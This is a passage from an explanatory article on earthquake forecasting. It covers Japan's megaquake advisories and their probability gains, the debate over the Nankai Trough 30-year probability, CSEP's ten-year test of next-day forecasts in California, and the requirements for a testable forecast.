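| M7 or more, or unusual slow slip | Advisory | Check their preparations, stay ready to flee and carry on with daily life |
| Neither | End of investigation | Live normally, remembering that an earthquake is still possible |

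Being ready to flee includes sleeping prepared to leave at once and keeping an emergency bag at hand. An advisory issued after an earthquake lasts a week, and one issued after slow slip lasts until the panel judges that the slip has settled.

The slow-slip rule keeps part of the old Tokai reasoning, but officials now claim much less, only that slow slip makes a large earthquake relatively more likely. In its review of the first advisory, Japan's Cabinet Office (2024) acknowledges that nobody has a way to quantify the increase.

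For advisories that follow an earthquake, the probability comes from worldwide records. Of the 1,437 earthquakes of M7 or more between 1904 and 2014, six were followed within seven days by an earthquake of about M8 or more in the same area. For the higher level of warning, the count is 7 of 103 earthquakes of M8 or more.

If a warning had led people to evacuate the coast after the first great earthquake along the trough in 1854, they would still have been away when the second struck about 32 hours later. The 1946 earthquake came two years after its predecessor, long after any such evacuation would have ended.

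### The first advisory, August 2024

At 4:43 p.m. on 8 August 2024, an M7.1 earthquake struck off Kyushu, at the western end of the trough. The agency announced an investigation at 5 p.m., and the panel met half an hour later. The panel put the moment magnitude at 7.0, the minimum for an advisory, and the agency issued one at 7:15 p.m. The advisory (2024) included the figure of 6 in 1,437.

Many people did not know how to respond. The Associated Press article *Japan's first-ever megaquake advisory brings worry and confusion. What does it mean?* described widespread confusion, and Global Village Space's *Why Japan issued an advisory for a possible megaquake* (2025) reports panic buying, cancelled events and closed businesses. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida cancelled a trip to Central Asia, some bullet trains ran more slowly, and the resort of Shirahama closed its beaches during the summer holidays.

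No great earthquake followed. The government ended its call for special caution after a week, and on 22 August the agency (2024) said it had seen no particular change in how firmly the plates were locked together.

The Cabinet Office's review found that residents had struggled to tell what they should do differently. Responses also varied between towns, which caused trouble for companies operating in several of them. For future advisories, the Cabinet Office promised joint press conferences with the agency, simpler diagrams and a direct comparison with the normal risk.

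That comparison might have prevented some of the confusion. "Higher than normal" could describe a chance of 0.4% or 40%, which would call for very different responses. The next investigation, after another earthquake off Kyushu on 13 January 2025, ended the same evening without an advisory because the moment magnitude was below 7.

### How much an advisory raises the probability

The Cabinet Office starts with a 70 to 80% chance of a great Nankai Trough earthquake in 30 years. To convert a 30-year probability P into a weekly one, assume that every week has the same chance. There are about 1,565 weeks in 30 years, so

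weekly probability = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/1,565)

This gives 0.08 to 0.10%, which the Cabinet Office rounds to about 1 in 1,000. The probability gain of an advisory is then

(6/1,437) / 0.001 = 4.2

The same calculation for the higher level of warning gives (7/103)/0.001, or 68, which officials describe as "about a hundred times" the normal level.

These gains are less precise than they look. With only six cases, the true chance after an M7 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.15% to 0.9%. The count also averages all the world's earthquake zones, and nobody knows whether the Nankai Trough behaves like the average. The calculation leaves out where in the trough the first earthquake happened, the strain on the rest of the boundary and the number of aftershocks.

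### Hokkaido and Sanriku

Japan started a separate advisory system in December 2022 for the trenches off Hokkaido, the northern island, and Sanriku, the north-eastern coast of the main island. The obvious reason is the 2011 disaster. Such an advisory after that year's M7.3 foreshock would have told people along the coast to be ready to evacuate.

An earthquake with a moment magnitude of 7.0 or more in the expected source area triggers an advisory. One outside the area also counts if the estimated length of its fault, L kilometres, is greater than its distance from the area:

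log10 L = 0.5M − 1.85

This formula estimates a fault length of about 71 kilometres for an M7.4 earthquake, so one that struck up to that distance outside the area would count. Officials ask people to make the same preparations as in a Nankai advisory and keep them up for a week. When the Cabinet Office announced the system, it ruled out advance evacuations, traffic restrictions and school closures, according to Jiji Press (2022).

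The system has produced two advisories:

| | First advisory | Second advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | 8 December 2025, off Aomori | 20 April 2026, off Sanriku |
| Magnitude reported to the public | M7.5 | M7.7 |
| Moment magnitude | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Delay before the advisory | 2 hours 45 minutes | 2 hours 38 minutes |
| Earthquake of M7.8 or more within a week | None | None |

Each advisory covered 182 cities, towns and villages. During the first, an M6.7 earthquake struck near the earlier one, according to Jiji Press' *New Quake Triggers Tsunami Advisories for Japan's Hokkaido, Aomori* (2025). It was well below the size the advisory warned of. The second ended on 27 April, and the largest earthquakes that followed in that week were M5.6, according to the agencies' closing notice (2026).

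The notice for the second advisory, from the Cabinet Office and the Japan Meteorological Agency (2026), gives the statistics behind it. Of 1,529 earthquakes of M7 or more worldwide from 1904 to 2021, 19 had an earthquake of M7.8 or more within 500 kilometres in the following seven days. That is 1.2%, against a normal level of about 0.1%, so

gain = (19/1,529) / 0.001 = 12

This is three times the gain for a Nankai advisory, probably mostly because the northern count includes earthquakes up to 500 kilometres away, while the Nankai count includes only those in the same area. Both figures come from worldwide records, so the difference does not mean that the northern trenches are three times as likely to produce a second, larger earthquake.

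The northern normal level is also rather low. In its explanation of the system, the Cabinet Office bases it on a single section of the plate boundary, off Nemuro in eastern Hokkaido, which has about a 90% chance of a great earthquake in 30 years. Without rounding, that is 0.15% a week, which reduces the gain to 8. Other sections can produce earthquakes of about the same size. Adding two of them, one off Tokachi and the other off Aomori and northern Iwate, at their long-term average rates raises the normal level to about 0.19% a week and lowers the gain to between 6 and 7.

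As in California, most of the larger earthquakes came early. Of the 19 within a week, 16 came within three days. Another eight came between one week and 30 days, after an advisory would have ended. Officials warn that most earthquakes of M8 or more strike when no advisory is in force, so the absence of one does not mean that people are safe.

### Earthquakes close to the threshold

On 25 June 2026 another earthquake damaged north-eastern Japan. The agency first estimated it at M6.9 and later at M7.2, but did not issue an advisory because the earthquake did not meet the criteria, according to Jiji Press' *Powerful Quake Hits Northeastern Japan* (2026). The criteria use moment magnitude, which was presumably below 7.0.

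A fixed threshold is easy to apply under pressure and leaves little room for argument. But an earthquake slightly below the threshold raises the chance of a larger one almost as much as an earthquake slightly above it does. Residents got an advisory only after the stronger earthquake, although the difference in risk was probably small.

Residents did get a different official probability that day. The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *Evaluation of Earthquake Offshore of Iwate Prefecture on June 25, 2026* (2026) gave a 10 to 20% chance of another earthquake of similar size. That probability applies to places that have just shaken strongly, while the advisory concerns a much larger earthquake and a tsunami along hundreds of kilometres of coast. The Cabinet Office's review had already noted that people could confuse the two.

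Under the Nankai system, too, people can feel an earthquake that does not trigger an announcement. On 8 November 2026 an M5.7 earthquake struck western Shizuoka, in the Tokai region, and injured at least 27 people. It was far too small for an investigation, and the agency denied any connection with a Nankai Trough earthquake, as Taiwan's Public Television Service (2026) reported.

### The disputed 30-year probability

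The normal probability of a Nankai Trough earthquake comes from a long-term forecast by the government's Earthquake Research Committee. In January 2025 the committee raised the 30-year probability from 70–80% to about 80%, only because another year had passed without the earthquake. In September it replaced that figure with two ranges, 60% to 90% or more and 20% to 50%.

The lower range relies only on the dates of past earthquakes. From 1361 to 1946 the average interval was 117 years, which would put the next earthquake around 2063. With that average, even a Poisson model gives a 23% chance of an earthquake within 30 years.

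The higher range comes from a time-predictable model, in which a larger earthquake releases more stress and so leads to a longer wait. To estimate the size of past earthquakes, the committee used the amount by which they lifted the harbour at Murotsu, on the island of Shikoku:

| Earthquake | Uplift | Years to the next | Uplift divided by years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1707 | 1.8 m | 147 | 12 mm a year |
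| 1854 | 1.2 m | 92 | 13 mm a year |
| 1946 | 1.15 m | – | – |

At 13 millimetres a year, reversing the uplift of 1946 would take about 88 years. That puts the next earthquake around 2034, almost thirty years earlier than the average interval does.

The model fits the two completed intervals well, but that is very little data, and one harbour has to represent a plate boundary hundreds of kilometres long. An error of 20 centimetres in the last uplift would move the predicted date by about 15 years. The geophysicist Manabu Hashimoto and the journalist Keiichi Ozawa examined the historical records and found that people had dredged the harbour, so earthquakes were not the only cause of changes in its depth. The same model had also failed at Parkfield.

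Ozawa also reported that seismologists advising the committee objected to the model before the committee published a revised forecast in 2013. They wanted to give more prominence to a figure of about 20%, but others feared that a lower number would weaken support for disaster preparation. The committee used the time-predictable model only for the Nankai Trough. Ozawa argued that the high Nankai figure made other regions seem safer than they were, and Kumamoto did have a low official probability before its 2016 earthquakes.

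In its 2025 revision, the committee said that neither model was scientifically better but recommended stressing the higher range to encourage preparation. Publishing both ranges was an improvement, because readers can see how much the probability depends on the choice of model. Recommending one for its effect on the public is harder to defend, because if the two models are equally good, an accurate summary is that the chance could be anywhere from 20% to over 90%.

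The dispute also changes the gain of an advisory:

| 30-year probability | Chance in a normal week | Gain of a Nankai advisory |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.014% | 29 |
| 50% | 0.044% | 9 |
| 70% | 0.077% | 5 |
| 90% | 0.15% | 3 |

The chance stated in the advisory is 0.4% in every row because it comes from the worldwide count. If officials describe the advisory by its gain, it can sound ten times more dramatic even though the danger during that week is the same, so anyone deciding whether to leave the coast needs the 0.4% figure.

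### Preparedness, cost and fatigue

The main argument for the advisories is that following them takes very little effort. Someone who keeps shoes and a bag beside the bed for a week loses almost nothing if no earthquake comes, and could gain several minutes if a tsunami does. In the Cabinet Office's survey, local authorities and businesses said the first advisory had also given people a reason to check their everyday preparations, which remain useful after the week ends.

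Under the cost–loss rule, an advisory should change a decision only if the precaution costs more than the normal probability times the loss it would prevent, but less than the raised probability times that loss. For a northern advisory, that range is about 0.1% to 1.2% of the loss. Cheaper precautions, such as fixing heavy furniture to the wall, are always worth taking, and more expensive ones are not worth taking even during an advisory. For a Nankai advisory the upper limit is only 0.4%, which makes closing a whole resort hard to justify, though moving a few frail people away from the shore may be worthwhile.

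The main argument against the advisories is that people may stop paying attention to them. If the chance of the earthquake is 1%, about 99 in 100 advisories will pass without it. These are not strictly false alarms, because officials never said that an earthquake would occur, but people who cancelled a holiday may still see them that way. The north had two advisories in less than five months. Officials have also had to distinguish their statements from rumours like the one about July 2025, and they state in the northern notices that the government never announces a date for a future earthquake.

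The response in December 2025 seems to have been calmer than in August 2024. Clearer instructions may have helped, but the August 2024 advisory was also the first anyone had seen, and it came during a peak holiday week. Showing whether people are becoming better prepared or just less interested would take surveys over several more advisories.

The outcomes so far also cannot show whether the probabilities are right. If they are, there was a 97% chance that none of the three advisories would be followed by a great earthquake within the week. At the present pace, it would take more than a century to issue the roughly 56 northern advisories needed for an even chance that at least one is followed by such an earthquake. A quicker test would apply the same rule to every new earthquake of M7 or more in the world. There are about 13 a year, so if the 1.2% probability is right, about once every six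 years one should be followed by an earthquake of M7.8 or larger within a week and 500 kilometres.

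## California, 2007–2018: next-day forecasts tested in advance

Researchers can check daily forecasts that cover both small and large earthquakes much sooner than they can check Japan's rare advisories. In a California test from August 2007 to August 2018, 27 models produced more than 50,000 next-day forecasts for earthquakes of M3.95 and above.

The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international group of researchers, organised the test. Savran, Bayona and colleagues (2022) explain in *pyCSEP* that scientists had often been unable to regenerate earlier predictions or reach the same conclusion about a method from different data. CSEP therefore requires forecasters to fix everything in advance. Since 2007 it has run testing centres in California, New Zealand, Italy, Japan and China, which have hosted more than 400 models and model versions.

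### Rules that leave no choices for later

The rules settle beforehand most of the questions that people argued about after VAN's telegrams and the RTP alarms. Serafini, Bayona and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts*, describe how the Californian test worked:

1. Each research group handed over its computer code. The testing centre checked that the code reproduced the group's own results, tried it out for weeks or months, and then ran it automatically every day without the group's involvement.
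2. Each forecast covered one day, starting at midnight Universal Time, and could use only earthquakes from before that midnight.
3. A grid divided California and a strip around it into 7,682 cells, each 0.1° on a side, or about 9 by 11 kilometres.
4. For every cell, the forecast gave the expected number of earthquakes in each magnitude step of 0.1 from M3.95 to M8.95, and one more number for anything larger.
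5. One agreed catalogue, the national one that USGS publishes, supplied the data for the forecasts and decided which earthquakes counted.

A single forecast contains 391,782 numbers, nearly all of them very small. From 1981 to early 2009, the region averaged 0.177 earthquakes of M3.95 or more a day (Werner, Helmstetter and colleagues, 2009, *High Resolution Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts for California*). If these were spread evenly over the grid, each cell would average one earthquake every 119 years.

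In this format, a forecaster cannot claim a near miss as a hit. An earthquake in the next cell, or a minute after midnight, is compared with the number the forecaster gave for that cell or day. Forecasters also cannot gain by skipping difficult places, because they must give a number for every cell every day.

### How ETAS calculates a forecast

The public database of the test holds 25 models from nine research groups. Ten are versions of ETAS, the clustering model that the neural networks described earlier failed to beat, and many of the others use similar ideas. ETAS adds a constant background rate to a contribution from every past earthquake:

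λ(t, x, m) = P(m) × [μ(x) + Σ ρ(mᵢ) ψ(t − tᵢ) f(x − xᵢ)]

Here λ is the expected rate of earthquakes of magnitude m at time t and place x. The background rate at that place is μ(x), and P(m) divides the total among magnitudes according to the Gutenberg–Richter relation. The sum runs over all past earthquakes, and f spreads each one's contribution over the surrounding area. The other two parts are

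ρ(m) = k × 10^(α(m − m₀))

ψ(t) = (p − 1) c^(p−1) / (t + c)^p

The first gives the average number of earthquakes that an earthquake of magnitude m triggers, where m₀ is the smallest magnitude in the data. The second describes how the triggered earthquakes are spread over time. Their rate falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time since the earthquake that triggered them, a pattern the Japanese seismologist Fusakichi Omori found in the 1890s.

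Werner and colleagues fitted these constants to Californian data. With their α of 0.8, an M6 triggers about 6.3 times (10^0.8) as many earthquakes as an M5. They found p to be about 1.27 and set c at five minutes. They estimated a background rate of 0.08 earthquakes of M3.95 or more a day for the whole region. This is less than half the average rate, because the model treats the rest as triggered by other earthquakes.

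As an illustration, suppose an M6 triggers ten earthquakes of M3.95 or more. With these constants, 7.8 of them come within the first 24 hours. The expected numbers for later days are:

| Day after the M6 | Triggered | Background | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 0.37 | 0.08 | 36% |
| 10th | 0.034 | 0.08 | 11% |
| 100th | 0.002 | 0.08 | 8% |

The full model would give somewhat higher numbers, because each triggered earthquake can trigger others. Any of them can also be larger than the M6, so ETAS needs no separate rules for foreshocks, mainshocks and aftershocks.

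If the M6 in this example struck just after midnight, that day's forecast would already be fixed and would miss nearly four-fifths of the triggered earthquakes. This is a weakness in CSEP's test, because the same model could do much better in a forecasting service that updated its numbers after every earthquake.

### Testing number, place and magnitude

CSEP first checks whether a forecast is consistent with the earthquakes that occurred. The number test compares the total expected across all the cells with the actual count. In one long-term forecast by Werner and colleagues, the expected total was 33.55 earthquakes of M4.95 or more in five years, and 25 occurred from 2004 to 2008. Under a Poisson model, the chance of 25 or fewer was 8%, so the forecast passed. It would have failed if that chance had been below 2.5%, or if the count had been equally extreme on the high side.

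The same forecast failed in 10 of 24 overlapping five-year periods. Periods that included the M7.3 Landers earthquake of 1992 had far more earthquakes than the forecast allowed, and some quiet periods had fewer. No Poisson forecast could have passed in every period, because earthquakes cluster. The standard deviation of the five-year counts was about 19, compared with 5.8 under a Poisson distribution. When the researchers widened the expected range to match, keeping the average the same, the forecast passed in every period. This is limited evidence for the wider forecast, because they had taken its width from the same historical record.

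For the spatial test, researchers ignore magnitudes and rescale the forecast so that its total matches the actual number of earthquakes. They then calculate how probable the actual locations were under the forecast and compare the result with those for thousands of sets of earthquakes simulated from it. If a forecast puts 90% of earthquakes in the northern half of a region and the next three all strike the southern half, the forecast probability of that is 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. The forecast would fail because hardly any simulated set would be that improbable.

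The magnitude test does the same for magnitudes and ignores locations. It is the easiest to pass, because almost all the models use some form of the Gutenberg–Richter relation, which has described Californian earthquakes well for decades. A model that passes has the right proportions of small and large earthquakes overall, but may still be unable to predict which small earthquake will be followed by a large one.

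### Gain over a model whose rates never change

A vague forecast can pass all three tests, so CSEP also compares models with one another. The benchmark in California is HKJ, named after Agnès Helmstetter, Yan Kagan and David Jackson. It estimates where earthquakes are likely by smoothing the locations of past ones, including very small ones, and its rates never change. HKJ was chosen because it had been the most informative fixed-rate model in California after 15 years of testing (Bayona, 2023).

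HKJ is hard to outperform. Bayona, Savran and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California*, tested models that combined HKJ with other information. Some had clearly outperformed HKJ on past earthquakes, but none significantly outperformed it on new ones.

The comparison uses information gain. For each forecast, researchers take the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, and subtract the benchmark's. If the numbers in each cell follow a Poisson distribution, the difference for one day is

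Σ ln(model's rate / benchmark's rate) − (model's total − benchmark's total)

The sum covers the cells and magnitude steps where earthquakes occurred, and the totals are the expected numbers for the whole region. For example, suppose aftershocks raise a model's total for the day to 0.50, while the benchmark's stays at 0.18. One earthquake occurs, where the model's rate was 0.02 and the benchmark's 0.0005. The gain is

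ln(0.02/0.0005) − (0.50 − 0.18) = 3.4

which means that the model gave about 29 times as much probability to what happened. If no earthquake had occurred, the model would have lost 0.32 for raising its total needlessly. Frequent high forecasts therefore cost something even when each is only slightly too high.

ETAS can gain far more from this comparison than it can lose. In a cell with no recent activity, its rate is a little under half the long-term average, so an earthquake there counts against it by a factor of about two. During an active sequence, Werner and colleagues found gains of up to about 10,000 per earthquake on a single day. Their model's average gain was about 6 per earthquake, compared with a fixed-rate version of the same map. They calculated this average from the past data used to fit the model, and warned that the model might do less well on new earthquakes.

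In the 2007–2018 test, the researchers used a version of information gain that records only whether a cell had at least one earthquake that day. This limits the influence of a single aftershock sequence. For instance, the 214 earthquakes between January 2009 and September 2010 count as 89 occupied cells.

### Why a proper score rewards honesty

Under a proper scoring rule, no forecast scores better on average than the true probability. This removes any temptation for forecasters to exaggerate a probability to get noticed or understate it to keep people calm.

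The logarithmic score has this property. If a forecaster states probability q and the true probability is p, the average score is

p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The slope of the average with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q equals p. Moving q away from p in either direction lowers the average.

Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules*, use a true probability of 0.001 as an example. They chose it because it is close to an estimate of the chance of an M5.5 near L'Aquila in the days before the 2009 earthquake. Over 1,000 such forecasts with one earthquake, the total scores would be:

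| Stated probability | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | minus infinity | −2.0000 |
| 0.0001 | −9.3 | −1.9996 |
| 0.001 | −7.9 | −1.9980 |
| 0.01 | −14.6 | −2.1600 |

The Brier score, which is also proper, depends on the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Under both scores, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.001 can expect to score highest by stating 0.001. Someone who says an earthquake is impossible does almost as well on average under the Brier score, but receives a logarithmic score of minus infinity if one occurs. The harsher penalty seems right for rare disasters, because a forecast of zero gives people no reason to take even a cheap precaution.

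However, one surprise can dominate a logarithmic score. When Werner and colleagues tested their map on the years 1989 to 1993, three earthquakes struck just north of California in an area with little recorded activity. The map's rate there was about one-fortieth of the rate in a forecast that gave every cell the same rate, and this was a large part of why the map scored poorly for the period.

Serafini and colleagues also examined Zechar and Zhuang's parimutuel score, which compares forecasts without a reference model. They proved that it is generally not proper, so a forecaster can sometimes score better by stating a false probability. They advise against using it to rank more than two forecasts and urge care even with two.

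### What the 27 models achieved

José Bayona of the University of Bristol and colleagues published the results in *Nature Communications* in October 2026. The preprint, *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California*, compares the forecasts with 597 earthquakes and gives these shares of models that were consistent with them:

| What the researchers tested | Share of models that passed |
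|---|---|
| Number of earthquakes | about a quarter |
| Locations | about two-thirds |
| Magnitudes | 95% |

The location result is the most impressive of the three because the models differ most in where they place earthquakes, and a third of them failed.

The poor result on the number test is less serious than it looks, because the test becomes very strict when there are hundreds of earthquakes. Under a Poisson model, a forecast total of 660 would have a 95% range of about 610 to 710, so it would fail against the observed 597 despite being only about 10% too high. An error of that size would hardly affect anyone's decision. In an earlier talk, *How Good are Next-Day Earthquake Forecasts*, Bayona, Werner and colleagues (2024) described most models' totals as "nearly consistent" with the observations.

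Early results in Bayona's *A Decade of Prospective Evaluations of One-Day Seismicity Forecasts for California* showed that most models forecast too many earthquakes, especially in quiet times. The rules required each model's constants to stay fixed throughout the experiment, and two of the ETAS models used constants fitted to data that ended in the 1980s. Bayona suggested that the constants controlling how many earthquakes a model produces may need regular updating, while those controlling location seem more stable.

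Newer models and models fitted to smaller earthquakes did best in the comparisons. This is encouraging, because nobody could have adjusted a model to fit the test earthquakes after they happened. It is less clear how much including smaller earthquakes helps. In *Supplementary material to "Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective"*, Bayona, Serafini and colleagues call the gains of models fitted to earthquakes of M2 and above over equivalent models fitted to M3 and above statistically insignificant. But they cite p-values below 0.05 as the reason, which would normally indicate significance.

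No single model was best at all times. STEP, another clustering model, adjusts its constants to each aftershock sequence as it develops. In the weeks after the M7.2 El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake of April 2010, STEP consistently scored higher than one of the ETAS models, according to Serafini and colleagues.

The university called this the strongest evidence to date that models can "reliably describe patterns of earthquake activity over the following day", in an announcement that Environmental News Network carried as *New Forecasting Research Could Help Millions Living in Earthquake-prone Regions*. That is fair to the better models but too generous to the whole group, since most of them failed the number test and a third failed on location.

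### Few large earthquakes and some missing forecasts

Most of the 597 earthquakes were too small to do much damage. The researchers also compared models that forecast only earthquakes of M4.95 and above, but just seven occurred in one comparison period (January 2013 to July 2016) and six in the other (October 2016 to August 2018).

A test with so few earthquakes cannot distinguish good models from lucky ones. Suppose a model gives three times as much probability as the benchmark to each of six earthquakes, but only a thousandth as much to the seventh. Its combined advantage on the first six is a factor of 3⁶, or 729, so the seventh alone puts it behind the benchmark. A longer test would help, and so would combining results from several countries, as CSEP does.

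The models also ran for different periods. Many started only in October 2012, after the El Mayor–Cucapah sequence, so the researchers had to compare models within six shorter periods. A model's record may depend partly on whether it ran during a large aftershock sequence. Such sequences are hard to forecast in detail, but a model can improve greatly on a fixed-rate forecast during one.

Some forecasts are missing because system failures permanently destroyed them, especially after 2016, and because the original version of STEP stopped over a software licence. Among more than 50,000 forecasts, there were five cases where two different forecasts existed for the same model and day. The researchers kept the one that fitted better with the days before and after, or the more recent one if neither clearly did. These choices cannot have affected the results much, but they show that even an automated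 test can require human judgment.

### UCERF3-ETAS and the same ten years

UCERF3-ETAS, the most elaborate Californian model, combines the state's long-term forecast, UCERF3, with ETAS clustering. It was not part of the original test. The model produces simulated earthquake catalogues instead of one number per cell. If a magnitude 6 earthquake occurs in 20 of 100,000 simulations of tomorrow, the forecast probability is 0.02%. Scientists used the model during the Ridgecrest earthquakes of 2019.

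*A decade-long pseudo-prospective evaluation of UCERF3-ETAS next-day seismicity forecasts* (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2026) compared 100,000 simulations for each day from August 2008 to August 2018 with 17,655 earthquakes of M2.5 or more. The forecast number of earthquakes generally agreed with the observed number, particularly during large sequences such as El Mayor–Cucapah, and the magnitudes generally agreed too. In most periods, UCERF3-ETAS did better than the older models in the CSEP test.

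It was weakest during swarms, in which many earthquakes of similar size occur without one clear mainshock. There it did no better than, and sometimes worse than, models that learn directly from the data how earthquakes cluster instead of assuming a formula like Omori's. This matters because officials often most want a forecast during swarms, like those at Haicheng and L'Aquila.

"Pseudo-prospective" means that researchers ran each simulation after the day in question, using only earthquakes from before that day. UCERF3-ETAS was published in 2017, when most of the test earthquakes had already happened, so the comparison favours it over rivals whose code was fixed years earlier. Its advantage still needs to be confirmed on new earthquakes.

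### What a good model shows the day before

A model can forecast the pattern of earthquakes well and still give no warning of the one that matters most. Werner and colleagues looked back at what their ETAS model would have shown on the days of four large Californian earthquakes:

| Earthquake | ETAS forecast that day, compared with fixed rates |
|---|---|
| Chalfant, 1986, M6.4 | Higher |
| Landers, 1992, M7.3 | Slightly lower |
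| Northridge, 1994, M6.7 | Lower |
| Hector Mine, 1999, M7.1 | Lower for the region, but higher near the epicentre |

Several small earthquakes had raised the forecast rate near Hector Mine. The model would have put the danger at Northridge below normal before the earthquake there killed dozens of people in the Los Angeles area. An ETAS forecast changes from day to day only in response to recent earthquakes, and none had occurred near Northridge to raise it, so the low forecast was not a calculation error.

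Recent seismic activity can raise the probability of an earthquake by a large factor and still leave it small, as at L'Aquila. During a swarm in Baja California in February 2008, the model's forecast rate in one area was almost 1,000 times the fixed rate, and four earthquakes of M3.95 or more struck there on 12 February. In an average cell, a thousandfold increase would raise the expected number of such earthquakes that day from 0.00002 to 0.02.

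The chance of a destructive earthquake is much lower still. With a b-value of 1, only about one in 560 earthquakes of M3.95 or more reaches M6.7. On a quiet day, the model's background rate implies about a 1 in 7,000 chance of an earthquake that large anywhere in the region. Even when the model forecasts ten earthquakes of M3.95 or more in a day, the chance is only about 1.8%.

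## What a useful earthquake forecast must state

Each daily forecast in the Californian test contained hundreds of thousands of numbers. A forecast for the public can be a single paragraph, but it must specify the same things before the earthquake. The table shows how fully earlier forecasters did this. "Partly" means they were vague, gave several versions, changed their statement or kept an incomplete record.

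| Attempt | Time | Area | Magnitude | Probability | Base rate | Full record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haicheng, official predictions, 1974–75 | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly | Larger earthquake than predicted; some areas evacuated |
| China's annual predictions, 1990–98 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Modest skill |
| Brady, Peru, 1981 | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No earthquake |
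| Parkfield, 1985–93 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Earthquake nearly 12 years late |
| VAN, 1987–89 | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes | Disputed |
| Browning, New Madrid, 1990 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No | No earthquake |
| M8, 1992–2019 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | 15 of 25 earthquakes, with alarms covering 28% |
| RTP, 2003–09 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | 2 hits in 26 alarms on a strict reading |
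| Giuliani, Sulmona, 2009 | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | False alarm; L'Aquila struck a week later |
| SSGEOS, Turkey, 2023 | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | M7.8 three days later |
| Tatsuki's dream, July 2025 | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No | No great earthquake |
| SSGEOS, Venezuela, 2026 | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | M7.5 within half an hour |
| Japan's advisories, 2024–26 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Three advisories, no great earthquake |
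| CSEP, California, 2007–18 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | About two-thirds of models passed on location |

A forecast can include everything a tester needs and still be wrong. Bakun and Lindh supplied almost all of this information for Parkfield, so everyone could see when their deadline passed without an earthquake. The two SSGEOS posts left out most of it, and people shared both as successes.

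### Nine requirements and the reasons for them

Seismologists have known most of the requirements for fifty years. The National Academies' *What Constitutes an Earthquake Prediction?*, part of the National Research Council's 1976 report, says a prediction should state a confidence level and a time, place and magnitude precise enough for others to judge the result. In *Responsibilities in earthquake prediction*, Allen (1976) told colleagues that they were entering an era of "fishbowl science", in which they would have to make predictions in public. In September 2016, the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council (NEPEC) approved its own recommendations on how to pose and test predictions (USGS, *National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council (NEPEC)*). The council is now also looking at machine learning (Blanpied and Arrowsmith, 2026, *NEPEC*).

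Taken together with the cases above, these criteria suggest that a forecaster should provide:

1. start and end times, with the time zone;
2. an area with exact boundaries;
3. a magnitude range and the scale used;
4. a probability;
5. the base rate for the same window, area and magnitude range;
6. the catalogue that will decide the outcome;
7. publication before the window opens;
8. a rule for revising, ending or withdrawing the forecast;
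9. a public record of every forecast.

**Time.** A useful forecast must state an end time, because a prediction without one cannot fail and people need to know when they can stop taking precautions. It must also state the time zone, because an earthquake at 8 p.m. on 31 December in Los Angeles happens on 1 January in Universal Time.

A forecast must give the exact boundaries of its area, so that the forecaster can't claim an earthquake just outside them. It must also say which point counts as the earthquake's location, because a large rupture can be hundreds of kilometres long. This is usually the epicentre, the point on the surface above where the rupture began. In *Hypothesis testing and earthquake prediction*, Jackson also asks for a depth limit, since deep earthquakes may behave differently from shallow ones.

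A useful forecast must state a **magnitude range**. In December 1976 six USGS scientists posted a notice on an office wall predicting an M3.5 earthquake near Hollister, California, the following month. An M3.2 struck on 6 January, and TIME's *Forecast* called the prediction successful. With b equal to 1, earthquakes of M3.2 or more are twice as common as those of M3.5 or more, so accepting the smaller one doubled the chance of a hit. *Predicting Predictable* warns against counting earthquakes from just below the target range. It recommends a range of about one unit, because the smallest earthquakes dominate the results in a wider one. About 90% of earthquakes of M6 or more are below M7, so success in forecasting "M6 or more" is little evidence of success in forecasting M7s.

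A useful forecast must state the probability that the earthquake will occur. A prediction without one sounds certain, but Jackson notes that few scientists would completely reject a theory after one failure. A stated probability lets testers add up the results of many forecasts and helps the public weigh the danger against the cost of precautions.

A useful forecast must state the base rate, which is how often such earthquakes happen in the area anyway. Jackson gives the example of a testable prediction that an earthquake of M6 or more would occur during 1996 in a precisely defined area that includes all of California. About 1.5 such earthquakes strike that area each year, so the prediction had a 78% chance of coming true by luck.

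The base rate should also allow for places and periods that are more active than average. Luen and Stark describe a 1987 paper in which Max Wyss and Robert Burford said they had predicted an M4.6 earthquake near Stone Canyon, California, about a year ahead. Wyss and Burford put the probability of success by chance below 5%, but they assumed that earthquakes were spread evenly over the study area and over time. Even a careful base rate is uncertain for very large earthquakes, because the historical record is short. Forecasters should therefore explain how they calculated the base rate.

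**Catalogue.** Agencies often revise magnitudes and locations, and their catalogues disagree. Jackson's example names the catalogues that would decide the outcome and the date to consult them. If a forecast omits these, the forecaster can choose the more favourable catalogue afterwards.

Publishing a dated forecast before the earthquake shows that the forecaster did not write or change it afterward. A sealed envelope could also prove the date, but a forecaster could seal ten different forecasts and reveal only the one that succeeded.

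**Revision.** A revised forecast should count as a new one, and the original should stay in the record, so that nobody can keep moving the date as Brady did. Jackson adds that forecasters should say beforehand whether the first qualifying earthquake ends the forecast. Some forecasts are for a single earthquake, while those based on clustering may continue after a hit. If a model must change quickly after an earthquake, forecasters should set the rules for changing it in advance.

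The 1976 report says scientists must record and analyse failures as well as successes. In the VAN debate, Jackson also asked for a list of the earthquakes a method had missed. Without both records, nobody can calculate how often a method's predictions are right or what share of earthquakes it predicts.

### A specimen forecast and a vague claim rewritten

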